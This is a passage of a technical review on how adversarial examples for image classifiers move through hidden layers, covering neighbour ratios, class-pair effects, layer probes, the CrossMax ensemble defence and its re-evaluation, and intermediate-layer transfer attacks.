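$$\ell=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{m\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_m\|^2/T}}$$

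The groups here are altered inputs and test images, not the ten digits. For each point, every other point gets a weight that shrinks with distance, and the fraction is the share of the total weight that goes to the point's own group. A high loss means high entanglement. When two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the share is about one half and the loss is about $\log 2$, or 0.69. When they are far apart, the share is close to one and the loss is close to zero.

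The temperature $T$ sets how fast the weights shrink. The researchers adjusted it to minimize the loss, so the score describes the scale at which the two groups separate best. This adjustment was unstable for the CIFAR-10 network, and the results cover only the two MNIST networks.

In both networks, the adversarial examples were entangled with the test images through most of the layers. PGD examples separated from the test images earliest, while examples from the other attacks began to separate only toward the final layer. As with the proximity scores, the separation was gradual in the fully connected network and happened in the last few layers of the convolutional network.

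In the later layers, a PGD example's nearest neighbours came mainly from the predicted class, but PGD examples as a group also became easier to tell apart from real images. They evidently moved close to the predicted class without blending in with it completely.

For contrast, the researchers made rubbish-class images by starting from random noise and using targeted PGD until the network assigned the noise to a chosen class with at least 95% confidence. They started one set from uniform noise, and for the other they drew each pixel from the values that occur at the same position in the dataset. Without a target, most of the noise images ended up classified as "8" on MNIST and as "frog" on CIFAR-10.

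Both sets were almost completely separate from the test images in pixel space and became only slightly entangled with them as they passed through the network. In the last layers, they split into ten clusters, one per class. So a network can be very confident about an input whose activation looks nothing like that of a real image. Adversarial examples instead start among the real images and separate from them a little toward the end.

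The comparison between the two sets of noise also depends on the measure. The researchers plotted the activations in two dimensions using UMAP, a method similar in purpose to t-SNE, and the uniform noise appeared farther from the real images than the other noise did. But Bečková found that the uniform noise was consistently more entangled with the real images when measured by the loss. One possible reason is that the loss compares distances to the other group with distances inside a group, so a widely scattered set can score as more mixed than a compact set that lies closer.

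### Norm or distance past the boundary

Pócoš and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples made under different norms have different effects inside a network. But the four attacks also differ in when they stop, so the norm alone may not set the convergence speed. PGD uses up a fixed budget, while the other three stop at or near the boundary.

The average sizes of the perturbations help to separate the two explanations. The last three columns are for CIFAR-10 only.

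| Attack | L2, MNIST fully connected | L2, MNIST convolutional | L2, CIFAR-10 | L1 | Largest change | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 attack | 2.69 | 2.86 | 2.19 | 10.01 | 0.81 | 10 |
| EAD (L1) | 1.68 | 1.83 | 0.29 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 66 |
| Carlini and Wagner (L2) | 1.13 | 1.38 | 0.21 | 3.85 | 0.04 | 429 |
| PGD (L-infinity) | 2.21 | 2.35 | 1.46 | 76.83 | 0.03 | 1,023 |

Euclidean size alone doesn't predict how the attacks rank by speed. The L0 perturbations are the largest by this measure in all three networks, but PGD examples moved to the predicted class earlier and more completely. The size of the largest single change doesn't predict the ranking either, since PGD has the smallest value on CIFAR-10. L1 size seems to fit better on CIFAR-10, where PGD has by far the largest value and the L0 attack is second. It doesn't fit on the MNIST networks, where the Carlini and Wagner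 perturbations have a larger L1 size than the L0 ones but their examples were no closer to the predicted class.

It is more informative to compare PGD's change to the input with the smallest change that fools the network. The Carlini and Wagner attack approximates that minimum for L2, so dividing the L2 size of PGD's change by that of Carlini and Wagner's gives a rough idea of how much larger than necessary PGD's change was. The ratio is 7.0 for the CIFAR-10 network, 2.0 for the fully connected network and 1.7 for the convolutional MNIST network. PGD examples switched neighbours after several layers in the first two networks and only at the end in the third. Three networks that differ in many other ways can't establish a trend, but this is the order we would expect if unnecessarily large changes made the examples converge earlier.

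Suppose a perturbation just large enough to cause an error moves the activation 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% of the way to the other class in four successive layers. If the movement grows in proportion to the perturbation, tripling the perturbation moves the activation 30%, 60%, 105% and 150% of the way. The activation would then cross the halfway point in the second layer instead of the fourth, even though the attack's direction and the type of norm are the same.

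The L0 attack's small majority of wrong-class neighbours also fits this explanation. The attack stops at the first error, but its last step can change a whole pixel drastically and go well past the boundary. Bečková shows examples from an earlier version of the attack that changed exactly two pixels. The predicted class's probability rose from 0.000 to 0.555 in one example, barely past the boundary, and from 0.000 to 1.000 in another.

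*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that when $\kappa$ is zero, Carlini and Wagner examples barely cross the decision boundary, so another slight perturbation can undo the error.

### Changing the stopping point but not the norm

A cleaner test would use one attack and one norm and vary only how far the attack goes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) came close in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, while developing a new form of adversarial training. They compared ordinary PGD with a version that stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Both could take up to 20 steps of 0.007 and change each pixel by at most 0.031. Five steps are enough to reach that limit, so ordinary PGD can use the other 15 to raise the loss further.

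They trained an eight-layer network to tell birds from deer in CIFAR-10, first on ordinary images and then with adversarial ones included. In two-dimensional plots of the last three layers, the activations of ordinary images formed two separate groups. The adversarial birds and deer mixed heavily under full PGD but stayed mostly apart under early-stopped PGD. Zhang and colleagues found the same difference for deer, horses and trucks in late layers of a 41-layer network.

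Both versions used the same norm, limit and step size, so the stopping rule is the most likely cause. This is the most direct evidence that PGD examples end up among the wrong class partly because PGD continues after it has succeeded. But the evidence consists of plots, which can distort distances. The plots cover only late layers, so they don't show whether stopping early also moves the crossing to a later layer.

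Attacks that share a norm can also differ a lot. In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, Steinberg and Munro (2022) followed three attacks through a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. FGSM and the basic iterative method could both change each pixel value by at most 3/255, while the Carlini and Wagner attack minimised L2. At ten points in the network, they measured the distance between each successful adversarial example and its original, then divided it by the average distance between two different images at the same point.

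The deviation generally grew with depth for all three attacks. It grew most smoothly for the basic iterative method, while for FGSM it jumped noticeably just after the logits, even though both attacks used the same norm and limit. Carlini and Wagner examples changed the hidden layers least, and their deviation jumped only when the network turned its class probabilities into a single answer.

Steinberg and Munro rounded the other adversarial images to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, but left the Carlini and Wagner examples unrounded because rounding would essentially have reversed the attack. Rounding changes each value by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these examples must have been extremely close to the boundary. However, the study measures movement away from the original image, not toward the predicted class.

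Two attacks can have the same size in the same norm and still differ greatly in effect. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared two single-step attacks on small fully connected MNIST networks. FGSM moves every pixel by $\epsilon$. The other attack scales the gradient so that its largest entry equals $\epsilon$, so most pixels move by less. Apart from clipping at black and white, both perturbations have an L-infinity size of $\epsilon$. At the same $\epsilon$, FGSM reduced the accuracy of undefended networks by 23.2 percentage points and the other attack reduced it by 5.5.

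The gap between attacks can also appear late in a network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) counted active features, meaning the separate patterns that a layer's activations represent, in a ResNet18. In the last of the network's four groups of layers, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while FGSM images activated only 1.02 times as many. The two attacks were much closer in the earlier groups, at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 times the clean count. A feature count doesn't show which class the features belong to, so the PGD examples may still have approached the wrong class before the last group.

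Tests of detectors provide some indirect evidence about how an attack's confidence affects the hidden layers. *ML-LOO* (2019) tested several detectors on Carlini and Wagner examples with confidence settings of 0 and 50, and on PGD examples with limits of 0.005 and 0.03. Three existing detectors, including the one based on local intrinsic dimensionality, did poorly when the examples had mixed confidence levels. That detector did poorly even when Lu and colleagues trained it on mixed confidence levels. It uses measurements of the hidden layers, so these results suggest that examples from a single attack look different in those layers depending on how far past the boundary they are.

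These studies make it unlikely that the norm alone sets the speed. A good part of PGD's lead probably comes from how far its examples lie past the boundary, but none of the studies calculated neighbour ratios while varying that distance. One could do so on the three networks of Pócoš and colleagues by stopping PGD at the first error and by raising $\kappa$ in the Carlini and Wagner attack until the networks misclassify its examples as confidently as PGD's. If PGD examples still crossed earlier at equal confidence, the norm would have an effect of its own.

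### Misclassified next to the correct class

Bečková writes that the researchers currently have no explanation for the examples that stay near the correct class throughout the hidden layers. Pócoš attributes their misclassification to an incorrect decision boundary at the very end of the network, and suggests that the complicated shapes of high-dimensional manifolds may be responsible.

A possible answer doesn't need complicated shapes. The readout may depend strongly on a direction in which real images hardly vary. Imagine a last hidden layer with only two units, whose values are $x$ and $y$. Images of class A cluster around $(0,0)$ and images of class B around $(4,0)$. The network predicts B whenever

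$$x+3y>2$$

The mean of class A scores 0 and the mean of class B scores 4, so the network classifies both correctly. The weight on $y$ is three times the weight on $x$, although $y$ doesn't help tell the classes apart. If $y$ varies by only about 0.1 among real images, it changes the score by about 0.3, which rarely causes an error, so ordinary training would do little to remove its weight.

Suppose an adversarial example has activation $(0,\,0.8)$. Its score is 2.4, so the network predicts B, but its activation is 0.8 from the mean of class A and 4.08 from the mean of class B. If the clusters are tight, all of its nearest neighbours belong to class A and the neighbour ratio is 1. The closest blend of real activations is near $(0,0)$, so the proximity score would also place the example with class A. Both measures would correctly locate the activation, but the network would still misclassify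 the example.

The same picture can show how the norm and the stopping point might interact. Suppose an attacker starts at $(0,0)$ and can change $x$ and $y$ directly. For each of three norms, the table gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary, and how much farther the attacker would have to go in the same direction before the point is as close to class B as to class A.

| Norm | Where the attack reaches the boundary | Size there | Size at equal distance from both classes |
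|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| L-infinity | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 |
| L0, one value changed | (0, 0.67) | 1 value | never reached |

Under every norm, an attack that stops at the boundary leaves the activation near class A. To move the activation closer to class B than to class A, an L-infinity attack has to make four times the change needed to reach the boundary, and an L2 attack has to make ten times the change needed.

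Real attacks change pixels, and each pixel affects many hidden units at once, so the table doesn't predict how real networks behave. Applied to them, it would give the wrong result that L0 examples stay closest to the correct class. The underlying explanation can still be tested by splitting the movement from the original image to its adversarial version, at the last hidden layer, into a part along the line between the two class means and a remainder. One can then calculate how much each part changes the difference between the two logits. For the point $(0,\,0.8)$, the entire change of 2.4 comes from the remainder. If the remainder also accounts for most of the change in real L1 and L2 examples, an oversensitive readout would explain why the network misclassifies them. Otherwise, the cause must be something else, such as the shape of the class manifolds.

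## Differences between pairs of classes

In the neighbour-ratio plots of Pócoš and colleagues, each pair of original and predicted class had its own curve, although the curves followed a common trend. The path therefore depends somewhat on the two classes. A 4 that becomes a 9 may well take a different path from a cat that becomes a dog, but digits and animals go through different networks, which could also explain the difference. It is more useful to compare two pairs within one network, such as 4s that become 9s and 0s that become 9s.

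The convergence speed could depend on how far apart the two classes are to begin with, how deep in the network they separate, and how widely each class is spread.

### The pairs behind the curves

The published curves cover only two or three pairs per network, all chosen because they occurred often. An untargeted attack produces many examples of a pair when the network easily confuses those classes, so the curves describe easy confusions. Examples are 4s that the fully connected network classified as 9s and 3s that the convolutional network classified as 5s, which people also mix up in careless handwriting. A less similar pair, such as a 0 classified as a 1, might follow a very different path.

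For the convolutional MNIST network, Pócoš and colleagues also counted how often each attack produced each pair of classes, and the counts were similar for all four attacks. This suggests that the data and the network largely determine which class an untargeted attack ends up in, whichever norm it uses. The similar counts also let them compare the attacks on the same pairs.

### How close the classes are at the start

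Untargeted attacks probably tend to end in a nearby class, as the distances measured by Pócoš and colleagues suggested. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) measured something similar on ImageNet by ranking the 1,000 classes by the network's confidence before the attack, then finding the rank of the class the attack produced. The label before the attack has rank 1, so the lowest possible rank for the new class is 2, and a class picked at random would have an average rank of about 500.

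The table gives the average rank for three versions of PGD with the same limit and number of steps. The first uses a loss from Carlini and Wagner, which compares the original class with the highest-scoring other class. The second only lowers the network's confidence in the original class, and the third targets the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

| Network | Carlini and Wagner loss | Lower the original class | Aim for the least likely class |
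|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5.1 | 20.6 | 593.6 |
| VGG-16 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 539.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.0 | 61.7 | 599.5 |
| PNASNet-Large | 59.4 | 123.9 | 319.2 |

The two untargeted versions usually ended in a class that the network had already ranked fairly near the top. A few images that ended in classes far down the list can raise the average rank a lot, so the typical example may have landed even closer to the top. The third column would be 1,000 if the targeted attack had always reached its target, so that attack often ended in a different class.

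Untargeted attacks can also reach distant classes. Ganeshan and colleagues designed an untargeted attack that disrupts the hidden activations instead of the output scores. Its average rank on ResNet-152 was 413.

These ranks measure the network's confidence, not similarity in meaning. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence on meaning. The team attacked networks trained on correctly labelled adversarial examples and recorded which classes replaced which on six datasets. Most confusions were between classes of similar shape or kind. On SVHN the networks often confused 6s and 8s, and on CIFAR-10 they confused cats and dogs. On STL-10, another set of animal and vehicle photographs, they almost never confused dogs and trucks. The confusions were also roughly symmetric, meaning that the networks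 mistook one class for another about as often as the reverse.

There are exceptions, such as the deer that FGSM turned into an airplane in the study by Lyu and colleagues. Tian and colleagues made the most vulnerable class more robust just by changing the background of the images, so some classes may be easy to confuse partly because they appear in similar scenes.

All of this helps to predict which class an example will end up in, but not the layer at which it gets there. Ganeshan and colleagues provide one relevant measurement, using a larger perturbation limit than in the table. They computed the cosine distance between each adversarial activation and the original one just before the logits. In ResNet-152, this distance averaged 0.37 for the Carlini and Wagner loss, 0.49 for the attack on the original class and 0.60 for the attack on the least likely class, so the examples sent to distant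 classes had moved the most. But in Inception-v3 the averages were 0.41, 0.51 and 0.49, so the pattern did not hold.

Reaching a distant class doesn't require moving further from the original one. On average, ResNet-152 still ranked the original label about 90th after the attack that targeted the least likely class, compared with about 247th after the attack that only lowered the original class's score. The attack's objective seems to matter at least as much here as the distance between the classes.

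One could test how initial distance affects speed by using targeted attacks to produce the rare pairs and comparing their crossing layers with those of the common pairs. But targeted attacks generally need larger perturbations, which can also change the speed.

### Where the network separates the pair

Some classes become distinct much earlier than others. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich, 2021) follows 2,000 training digits through an MNIST network with four convolutional layers. It uses UMAP to reduce each image's activations at each layer to a single number, and aligns the layers so that each class stays in roughly the same position. Each image appears as a line across the layers. Many of the 1s formed a group by the second layer, while many 4s and 9s didn't separate properly until the fourth.

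They then attacked the digits using PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.3. In their main example, the network mistook an altered 0 for a 9. The lines for the original and the altered image stayed fairly close through the second layer and split before the third. By the fourth layer, the altered image was among the 9s.

In the third layer, the perturbation strengthened the response to branching vertical strokes on the right, which favour a 9, and weakened the response to curves at the lower left, which favour a 0. Four of the layer's 16 filters changed in the direction that distinguishes real 9s from real 0s. Several others changed a lot with no apparent effect on the choice between the two digits, so at least in this example, much of the movement was not toward the predicted class.

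Their other example is a photograph of a giant panda that MobileNet V2, a much deeper network, classified as a kelpie (a breed of dog) after the attack. The researchers plotted ten points in the network's main blocks, and the lines split between the last two. The split came much later than for the 0, but the network and dataset differed as well as the pair of classes, so the example can't show that the pair was responsible.

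Cantareira and colleagues saw a sudden split in all their experiments, but they did not compare its depth between classes. Their evidence for a difference between classes comes only from unaltered digits. The split may also have been more gradual than it appeared, because UMAP tends to pull data into compact groups, and with only one dimension per layer a steady movement could look like a jump.

Bečková and her co-workers' variance count also differed between classes on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images. The number of directions fell steadily through the layers for classes that were easy to separate, but rose before falling for harder classes. The early layers of a network can therefore simplify one class while making another more complicated.

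The depth of separation could affect the crossing layer in two opposite ways. Suppose an attack moves an activation 0.5, 1, 3 and 6 units toward the wrong class in four successive layers. The table gives the distance between the class centres at each layer for two imaginary pairs of classes.

| Layer | Movement | Centres apart, early-separating pair | Centres apart, late-separating pair |
|---|---|---|---|
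| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The activation passes the halfway point at layer 4 for the early-separating pair and at layer 3 for the late-separating pair, because late separation leaves less distance to cover. But if the two classes still overlap at layer 3, the activation's neighbours will come from both, and the neighbour ratio may not change clearly until layer 4.

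Overlap could also make the curve for a pair like 4 and 9 fall more gently, because the neighbour ratio would start lower even for unaltered images. None of these studies compared, across several pairs, the depth at which the two classes separate with the depth at which their adversarial examples cross to the wrong class.

### Vulnerable classes and wide classes

Classes also differ in how easily an attack succeeds. For a network trained on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers under PGD:

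| Class | Correct under PGD (%) |
|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6 |
| Truck | 66.8 |
| Airplane | 63.8 |
| Ship | 63.1 |
| Horse | 59.5 |
| Frog | 57.4 |
| Bird | 39.1 |
| Dog | 38.6 |
| Deer | 36.7 |
| Cat | 25.3 |

All four vehicle classes have higher accuracy than all six animal classes. Tian and colleagues tested four versions of adversarial training against five attacks, and in all 20 combinations cats had the lowest accuracy and automobiles the highest. They conclude that the dataset plays an important part in these differences.

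Some of this gap may not be caused by attacks, since cats are hard to recognise in ordinary photographs too. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that a ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed between classes even after ordinary training, although every class had the same number of training images. Adversarial training made the differences larger. In the study by Tian and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst class also grew with the strength of the attack, from 19 points when the perturbations came from a different network to 40 points under FGSM and 46 points under PGD.

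Changing the attack's loss function can also reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. Tian and colleagues modified PGD by rescaling the network's confidence in each class. Against one of the trained networks, the modified attack reduced accuracy by another 10.2 points on deer but only 0.9 points on automobiles.

These figures count errors and don't show the depth at which they arise, but they suggest a prediction. If a cat image is closer to a boundary than an automobile image is, PGD reaches the boundary with more of its budget left and can push the cat image farther past it. Cat images should then cross in earlier layers, by the overshoot argument from the comparison of attacks. The difference should shrink for the Carlini and Wagner attack, because it stops at the boundary for both classes.

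A difference in width between two classes could make an attack take longer in one direction than in the other. Suppose class A occupies the stretch from −1 to 1 on a line and class B the stretch from 6 to 14. The point halfway between their nearest members is 3.5. An activation that starts at A's centre, 0, has to move 3.5 units before its nearest neighbour belongs to B, while one that starts at B's centre, 10, has to move 6.5 units before its nearest neighbour belongs to A. If an attack moves both activations equally fast, the one from the narrower class crosses first.

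Comparing 4s that become 9s with 9s that become 4s in the same network is a fairly clean way to look for an effect of width. The distance between the classes and the depth at which they separate are the same in both directions, so neither could explain a difference in speed on its own. The published curves don't include this comparison. Tian and colleagues found symmetric confusions, which show that both directions are often common enough to study, but the two directions can produce similar numbers of errors without following similar paths.

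A class's internal structure may matter more than its overall width. Jamroż and Kurdziel (2023), in *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, studied ResNet18 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced version of ImageNet. They fitted a probability model to each class's activations at the end of each network's four stages and used it to measure how densely the class's images were packed. In the last two stages, but not the first two, the classes split into two distinct groups, one with high density and one with low.

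The activations of the high-density classes were much further from a single bell-shaped cloud than those of the other classes, although the high-density classes were no narrower, as measured by the average distance between two images of the same class. Jamroż and Kurdziel infer that each high-density class consists of several compact clumps with gaps between them. A small perturbation might then be enough to push an image out of its clump.

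To check this without choosing a particular attack, they used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This gives a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's answer, though there is a small probability that the certificate is wrong. The radii dropped abruptly at the transition from low-density to high-density classes.

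This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing class width, and it is evidence against width as the reason those classes are less robust. The result is still a correlation, though, and the smoothed classifier was also less accurate on the high-density classes, so they may just be harder to learn. The study also did not follow any adversarial examples through the layers. The two groups did not appear in a convolutional network without a ResNet's shortcut connections. The networks of Pócoš and colleagues also lacked these connections, so such clumps probably don't explain why their pairs had different curves.

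## Reading the class from hidden layers, and attacking them directly

Neighbour counts and proximity scores locate an activation by comparing it with the activations of real images. Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a hidden-layer classifier or probe, on the activations of one layer and check which class it assigns to an adversarial example. With a probe at every layer, the crossing layer is the first one whose probe scores the predicted class higher than the original class.

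### How a probe works

Researchers start with a trained network and freeze its weights. They run the training images through it, record the activation $h_l$ at layer $l$, and fit

$$z^{(l)} = W_l h_l + b_l$$

where $z^{(l)}$ contains one score per class. They adjust only $W_l$ and $b_l$, until the correct class tends to have the highest score. This is the same calculation as the network's own final step, but at an earlier layer.

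The probe's accuracy on unaltered images shows how well flat boundaries can separate the classes at that layer. Its prediction on an adversarial example shows which side of those boundaries the activation lies on. If an attack moves the activation by $d$, the difference between the scores of classes $a$ and $b$ changes by $(w_a-w_b)\cdot d$, so only movement along $w_a-w_b$ affects it.

The network's later layers may depend on directions other than those a probe uses. *Much Easier Said than Done*, a study of what probes reveal, notes that probes identify highly selective units (those that respond mainly to one class) as the most important for the network. But removing these units reduced the network's performance only slightly, and only in some cases.

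In one sense, an adversarial example is already misclassified at the first layer. In a plain chain of layers, the layers after layer $l$ compute the output from the activation $h_l$ alone, so if the output is wrong, those layers together act as a complicated classifier that assigns $h_l$ to the wrong class. A probe tests whether a much simpler classifier makes the same mistake. If an early probe is correct, the original class is still easy to read from the activation, but the perturbation may already have changed what the later layers will compute from it.

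### Probes on a 152-layer network

Fort (2024), in *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, reported that the hidden layers of ResNet152 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 still largely represent an attacked image's original class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, describe the same kind of experiment in more detail. They trained probes at 54 points in a ResNet152, each for one pass through the training data. They then made 128 adversarial examples that targeted a wrong class at the network's output, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255.

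On unaltered images, the probes became more accurate from layer to layer. On the attacked images, they were only slightly less accurate, except at the very last layers. The average probability of the target class stayed low until it rose in those last layers, so few of the images can have crossed to that class much earlier.

It is less clear how far the hidden layers had been adapted to CIFAR-10. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the network as fine-tuned on that dataset, but in one caption they say they froze an ImageNet network and trained only the probes on CIFAR-10. If the caption is right, the hidden layers were never trained to separate these ten classes, and the "final layer" was itself a probe. A network with all its layers trained on CIFAR-10 might behave differently.

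Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked five of the probes directly, ranging from the first to the last, with 512 adversarial examples for each. The attacked probe's accuracy fell to zero every time, but attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected probes in the same part of the network. They call this "adversarial layer de-correlation".

Attacks on early probes had surprisingly little effect later in the network, given that every later layer works with the altered activation. This is probably because the attack only has to move the activation along the direction that one probe uses, which hardly affects the later layers if they depend on other directions.

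ResNet152 normally takes 224×224-pixel images, and at that size a block in its first stage outputs about 800,000 values. A ten-class probe on that output has 8 million weights, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so very different probes could fit the training data equally well. Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is roughly 0.001 here. The directions in a trained network aren't random, but a probe and the later layers could easily rely on nearly perpendicular directions.

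*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) independently tested this on image classifiers and confirmed that probes on early layers hold up under attacks on the output alone. Attacks that also target the probes can fool them across far more layers.

Studies using other measures found effects in earlier layers. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) examined VGG-16 with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a network's decision. Some adversarial examples compromised every convolutional layer, while others caused an error after compromising few or none. The weakest attacks had about a 40% chance of compromising a layer, and stronger ones about 80%.

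*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that the activations of clean and adversarial images had substantially different distributions at all levels, starting with the early layers. This is compatible with the probe results because activations can shift far without crossing a probe's boundary.

### A defence that combines the probes

If an attack on the output leaves most of the probes correct, combining their predictions should give a more robust classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on this idea. They designed a rule called CrossMax to combine the scores, because a simple average would be easy to defeat if one very confident wrong probe outweighed all the others.

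The rule first subtracts each probe's highest score from all of that probe's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the highest remaining score that any probe gives that class. Finally, it takes a middle or near-top value for each class, such as the median or the third highest. Suppose three probes give these scores to an altered picture of a dog:

| Probe | Dog | Car | Dog after subtraction | Car after subtraction |
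|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | 1.3 | 3.3 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −2 |

The average gives "car" because of the third probe alone, while CrossMax gives "dog". An attacker has to change at least two of the probes to change CrossMax's answer.

The full defence also gives the network four versions of each image at once, at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images that ResNet152 models still classified correctly.

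| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Several resolutions and combined probes | 53.1 | 46.3 |
| Three such models combined | 71.9 | 48.2 |

Combining the probes appeared to add 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-10 figures are rough because they come from only 128 images. The probes added much less in an experiment where Fort and Lakshminarayanan don't mention changing the input. There, a ResNet152 with combined probes kept some accuracy up to an attack limit of 5/255, while the last layer alone lost its accuracy at around 3/255.

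Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested these claims independently. An earlier version of the report had put the defence's accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that this result came from a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and limited each round's change relative to the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255.

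Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the models with the official code and tested 100 images from each dataset. Under AutoAttack, the models' accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, close to what the defence's developers had reported. The corrected attack, which stayed within 8/255, reduced accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

They attribute the difference to gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't point toward the adversarial examples that exist nearby. The random changes to the input made the loss extremely uneven, and CrossMax made the problem worse. The researchers therefore attacked a copy of the model that used a simple average of the probes, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. This step alone reduced accuracy under PGD from 54.0% to 32.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.6% to 22.2% on CIFAR-100.

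Fort replied that the official code produces a weaker demonstration model. Using all 54 probes, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. If the true figure is close to 20%, it is still less than half the accuracy the original paper reported.

He also observed that successful attacks on the stronger version sometimes changed what people saw. When he showed a lecture audience altered images of a house and a sea and gave them a short list of classes, they mostly chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable. So an attack on many layers at once may sometimes need visible features of the wrong class, as in the first-layer attack on DkNN, but it doesn't always need them.

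Ordinary attacks on the output do leave the early probes mostly correct, as originally observed. But the re-evaluation suggests that this is because their objective doesn't reward changing those probes' predictions. An attacker can also find perturbations of the same size that defeat a combination of many layers. The late flip is therefore at least partly a property of the perturbations that ordinary attacks produce, rather than a fixed limit on how early this network can be misled.

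### Moving a whole activation

An attack on a probe only has to push the activation across one boundary. Other researchers have tried to move the entire activation at a chosen layer toward another image's. In a plain chain of layers, if the two activations became identical, every later layer would compute the same values for both images, including the output. In practice the match is only partial, so it is an open question how much of the displacement reaches the output.

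Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested this by altering an image to bring its activation at one layer of a network closer to that of a target image. They didn't use the network's output. They then gave the altered image to a different network. The table compares how a ResNet-50 responded to this attack, using the most effective layer of the first network, and to the strongest ordinary targeted attack. All the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.07.

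| First network and dataset | Ordinary attack: misclassified | Ordinary attack: target class | Layer attack: misclassified | Layer attack: target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 76.2% | 37.7% | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 47.8% | 2.3% | 80.6% | 2.6% |

On CIFAR-10, displacing the activation at one hidden layer usually made a second network choose the target class. Attacks on probes, by contrast, had only a local effect. The most plausible reason is that moving toward a real image's activation changes all the features that distinguish the two images, including those that later layers and other networks use.

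The most effective layers to attack were deep in DenseNet-121 and around the middle of VGG19. The classes also separated later in DenseNet-121 than in VGG19, so the attack seems to need a layer where the classes are already distinct. But the layer with the widest gap between classes wasn't always the best one to attack. Attacking the best layers tended to produce adversarial examples that were closer to the original image in pixels but farther from it along the two directions in which clean images vary most.

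On ImageNet, the layer attack caused many more errors in the second network but almost never produced the target class. None of the layers that Inkawhich and colleagues examined in the ImageNet network separated the classes well. They suggest that moving toward a single target image may not lead toward a large region of its class.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) took an existing adversarial example, measured how it had moved the activation at one layer, and looked for a new perturbation that moved the activation farther in the same direction. They limited the size of the pixel changes but not how far the activation could move.

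The effect was largest for Carlini and Wagner examples. When Huang and colleagues made these examples on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet121 classified 84.4% of them correctly. After they enlarged the displacement at the best layer, the DenseNet121's accuracy fell to 41.7%. For an iterative attack that already transferred well, accuracy fell only from 35.1% to 30.4%. Bigger pixel changes may explain part of the larger drop, but the result also fits the earlier evidence that Carlini and Wagner examples barely cross the boundary of the network they were made for.

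Attacking layer 4 of ResNet18, whose layers are numbered 0 to 6, worked best for fooling other networks. Huang and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. In deeper layers, the direction of an ordinary attack agrees better with a direction that fools several networks at once. Near the output, however, the boundary of the network used to build the attack becomes almost flat and no longer matches those of other networks. To test the second effect, they added three layers to the end of ResNet18, with and without nonlinear functions between them. The attack lost less strength in the late layers of the nonlinear version.

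On ResNet18 itself, attacks on later layers worked better, and attacking the last layer did at least as well as the ordinary attacks. So a displacement near the output is effective in the network used to create the example, but a somewhat earlier one is more likely to affect other networks too.

Ghose (2023), in *Batchnorm allows unsupervised radial attacks*, showed that an attacker who can use only a network's first layers, and doesn't know the image's label, can still change the output. The attack worked even after the later layers had been trained on a different dataset, such as CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so the early displacement disrupted something that several different sets of later layers relied on.

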